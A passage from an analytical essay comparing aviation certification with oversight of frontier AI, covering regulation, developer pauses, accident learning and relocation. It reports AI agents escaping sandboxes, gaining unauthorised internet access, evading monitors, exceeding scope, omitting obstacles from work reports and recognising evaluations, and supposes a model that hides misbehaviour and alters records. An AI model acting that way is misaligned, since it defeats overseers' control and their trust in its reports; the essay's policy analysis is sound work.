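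In December the companies said they would hire external auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make the promises easier to check, but the companies would face no penalty for missing them. A June 2026 order set up government review of frontier models before release, but this is also voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

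The table compares what each arrangement allows an outsider to stop.

| Arrangement | Before training or testing | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation authority | Can refuse a permit for test flights | Can refuse the certificate | Can ground the aircraft |
| European Commission, AI Act | Has no licence to withhold | Can evaluate a model, but release needs no approval | Can restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the provider |
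| California's auditing laws, 2026 | Audit alone stops nothing | Audit alone stops nothing | Findings could support a lawsuit |
| Illinois's audit duty, from 2028 | Audit alone stops nothing | Audit alone stops nothing | Findings could support a lawsuit |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Relies on the company's promise | Relies on the company's promise | Relies on the company's promise |

None of the changes since October gives an outsider the power to refuse a frontier model before release. That could change, because the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk. For now, premise 5 is true in Europe for released models, if the Commission is willing to use its powers. It is false almost everywhere for training and internal testing, where the July incident began.

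### When developers refuse themselves

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were not ready for its next models. It dropped that pledge in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious argument against pausing alone, but the change removes the promise in a close race, when commercial pressure to continue is strongest.

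According to InfoCom, Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

OpenAI has paused training twice. In August 2026 it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It used teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their isolated environments and reach the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed. OpenAI also said it had found no route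 to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out other routes.

OpenAI canceled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Gangwar (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026), people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

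This looks like a certification decision in some ways. OpenAI tested the model, judged the evidence inadequate and withheld the product, even though doing so hurt its own interests. A company that treated its tests as a formality would probably have released it. The main difference is that OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to OpenAI, but neither is a public authority.

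A developer that controls the standard can change it when a model comes close to the limit. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework, which sets its High and Critical thresholds, as a guide for planning what it would do as capabilities emerged. In August 2026 it began to rewrite the framework, just after GPT-6 Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The new text is not necessarily weaker. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was adding monitoring that took about 20% more computing. EASA also changed its guidance while reviewing PilotEye, but it does not sell the product it was reviewing.

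The next release shows why a separate judge matters. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after it withheld GPT-6.1. According to its safety report, the new model omits obstacles from accounts of its work more often than GPT-6 Astra, resisted attempts to bypass its rules less well in early tests, and shows more signs of recognising evaluations. OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses and says it is investigating the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

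OpenAI said it withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported on its work. GPT-6.2 may well be much better in this respect, and it may be good enough overall. An outsider can't tell, because OpenAI has not published a threshold that GPT-6.1 failed and GPT-6.2 passed. In aviation, the applicant and the authority agree on such thresholds beforehand, so both can see whether the design meets them.

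Outside assessors could narrow this gap, although none can stop a release. Sam Altman promised in September to give them the same access as employees, but thezvi argues that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall well short of that. The engagements are short, OpenAI limits whom the assessors can talk to, and none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how a removal affects its conclusions, which is a useful protection.

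Aviation authorities also delegate some decisions to manufacturers. The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of this, but an authority can withdraw the delegation. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and it returned part of that power only in 2025. OpenAI's power to make its own decisions was not delegated by an authority, so no authority can withdraw it.

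OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, though its largest planned training run was delayed longer. PilotEye has been waiting almost five years. The pauses show that OpenAI will accept a short delay to fix known problems, but not that it or any other developer would keep a valuable model out of use for years because the methods to assure it don't exist yet, as the aviation rule can require.

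### Learning from accidents that people survive

Many aviation rules came from crashes, including those of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The operator grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes without knowing the cause. Flights resumed in March, and in April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The British government then withdrew the Comet's certificate. Investigators put a Comet cabin in a water tank and varied the pressure to simulate repeated flights until the metal tore. The cause was metal fatigue, and later airliners had stronger cabins.

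Each plane crash left wreckage and people who could study it, but some people fear AI failures that nobody could learn from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that people have to get the alignment of a sufficiently powerful system right on the "first critical try". If he is right, aviation's record is a misleading comparison, because aviation had many tries.

Even a modest chance of an unrecoverable failure makes learning by accident a bad plan. If each serious failure has a chance u of being unrecoverable, and developers need k failures to learn what they must know, the chance of getting through all of them is

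(1 − u)^k

With u = 10% and k = 10, the chance is only 35%. If u is zero, it is 100%, and the only question is how much harm the lessons cause.

One reply is that developers can learn from smaller failures, as OpenAI did when it changed its monitoring after the July break-in. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, so developers have many incidents to study.

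This works if the small failures have the same causes as the large ones. A model that attacks another company's servers to find out how a test works may reveal much about what a stronger model with the same motive would do. It would reveal much less about a model that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, and which might also alter the records. The Comet is another reason for caution. After one accident, engineers fixed the causes they could think of but missed the real one. OpenAI's August repairs did not prevent the September incident either, though nobody was hurt and OpenAI contained it.

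People have sometimes had to decide whether to proceed when even one accident would be unacceptable. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. They knew enough about nuclear reactions to rely on the calculation, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a very capable AI agent will do.

If an AI system's first failure is unrecoverable, people can't learn from it, so the evidence has to come before it. This makes aviation a weaker model for how to gather evidence, but it strengthens the case for refusing approval. The argument applies only where an unrecoverable failure is credible, which many researchers doubt for current models.

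### Benefits and relocation

Refusing to approve a frontier model may sacrifice far more benefits than refusing a landing network, because one model can help with medicine, research and thousands of other jobs. Some of these losses are already visible. OpenAI's agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while attacking OpenAI's own defences. Criminals can use the same skill, so OpenAI put stricter limits on GPT-6.2. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that these limits get in the way of legitimate security research, and that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work.

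The loss from refusing approval depends on what people can use in the meantime. Suppose that a new medical model would save 10,000 lives a year, that an unrestricted release has some chance of leading to a million deaths, and that six months of work would settle whether it is safe. Waiting means 5,000 more deaths, so it is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.5%. If an older model already saves 9,000 of those lives a year, waiting means only 500 more deaths, and the threshold falls to 0.05%. These figures are invented, but they show why it is a mistake to count the whole benefit of AI as the loss from refusing one release. For example, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra.

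This reply is weaker for long refusals. An older model may be nearly as good as a new one over six months, but over ten years people would miss whatever better models could have discovered, and that loss could be very large. A refusal that only restricts a model's role sacrifices less than one that stops training.

Refusal may also move development elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld one of its models from the EU because it considered the regulation there unpredictable, but kept developing it in the United States. A European refusal could have a similar result, and Europeans would then lose the benefits while remaining exposed to failures that spread over the internet. Refusal could even increase the danger. If a developer whose models have a 1% chance of causing a disaster stops, and its customers and staff move to one whose models have a 2% chance, a disaster becomes more likely. This is Anthropic's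 reason for no longer promising to pause alone.

Developers have few places to relocate, however, because only a few countries can currently supply the huge data centres, scarce chips and large sums of money that frontier training needs. Developers also need customers to pay for all this, so losing a large market would hurt them wherever they were based. Aviation regulators rely on the same pressure when they refuse to validate a foreign design. The pressure is weaker for AI because people can copy a finished model and run it anywhere, whereas an airline can't secretly operate an uncertified airliner from a major airport.

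The better reply is that the rule should apply to every leading developer at once. OpenAI has proposed common limits that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, partly so that careful companies don't lose out to others. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes the company's leaders as writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures for its main measure of capability, because the figures come from its internal code.

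Governments have started to discuss a common approach. Uuk reports that the EU is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In aviation, governments took decades to build the agreements that let one authority rely on another's findings, even though they already had national authorities that certified aircraft. Frontier AI would need both the authorities and the agreements.
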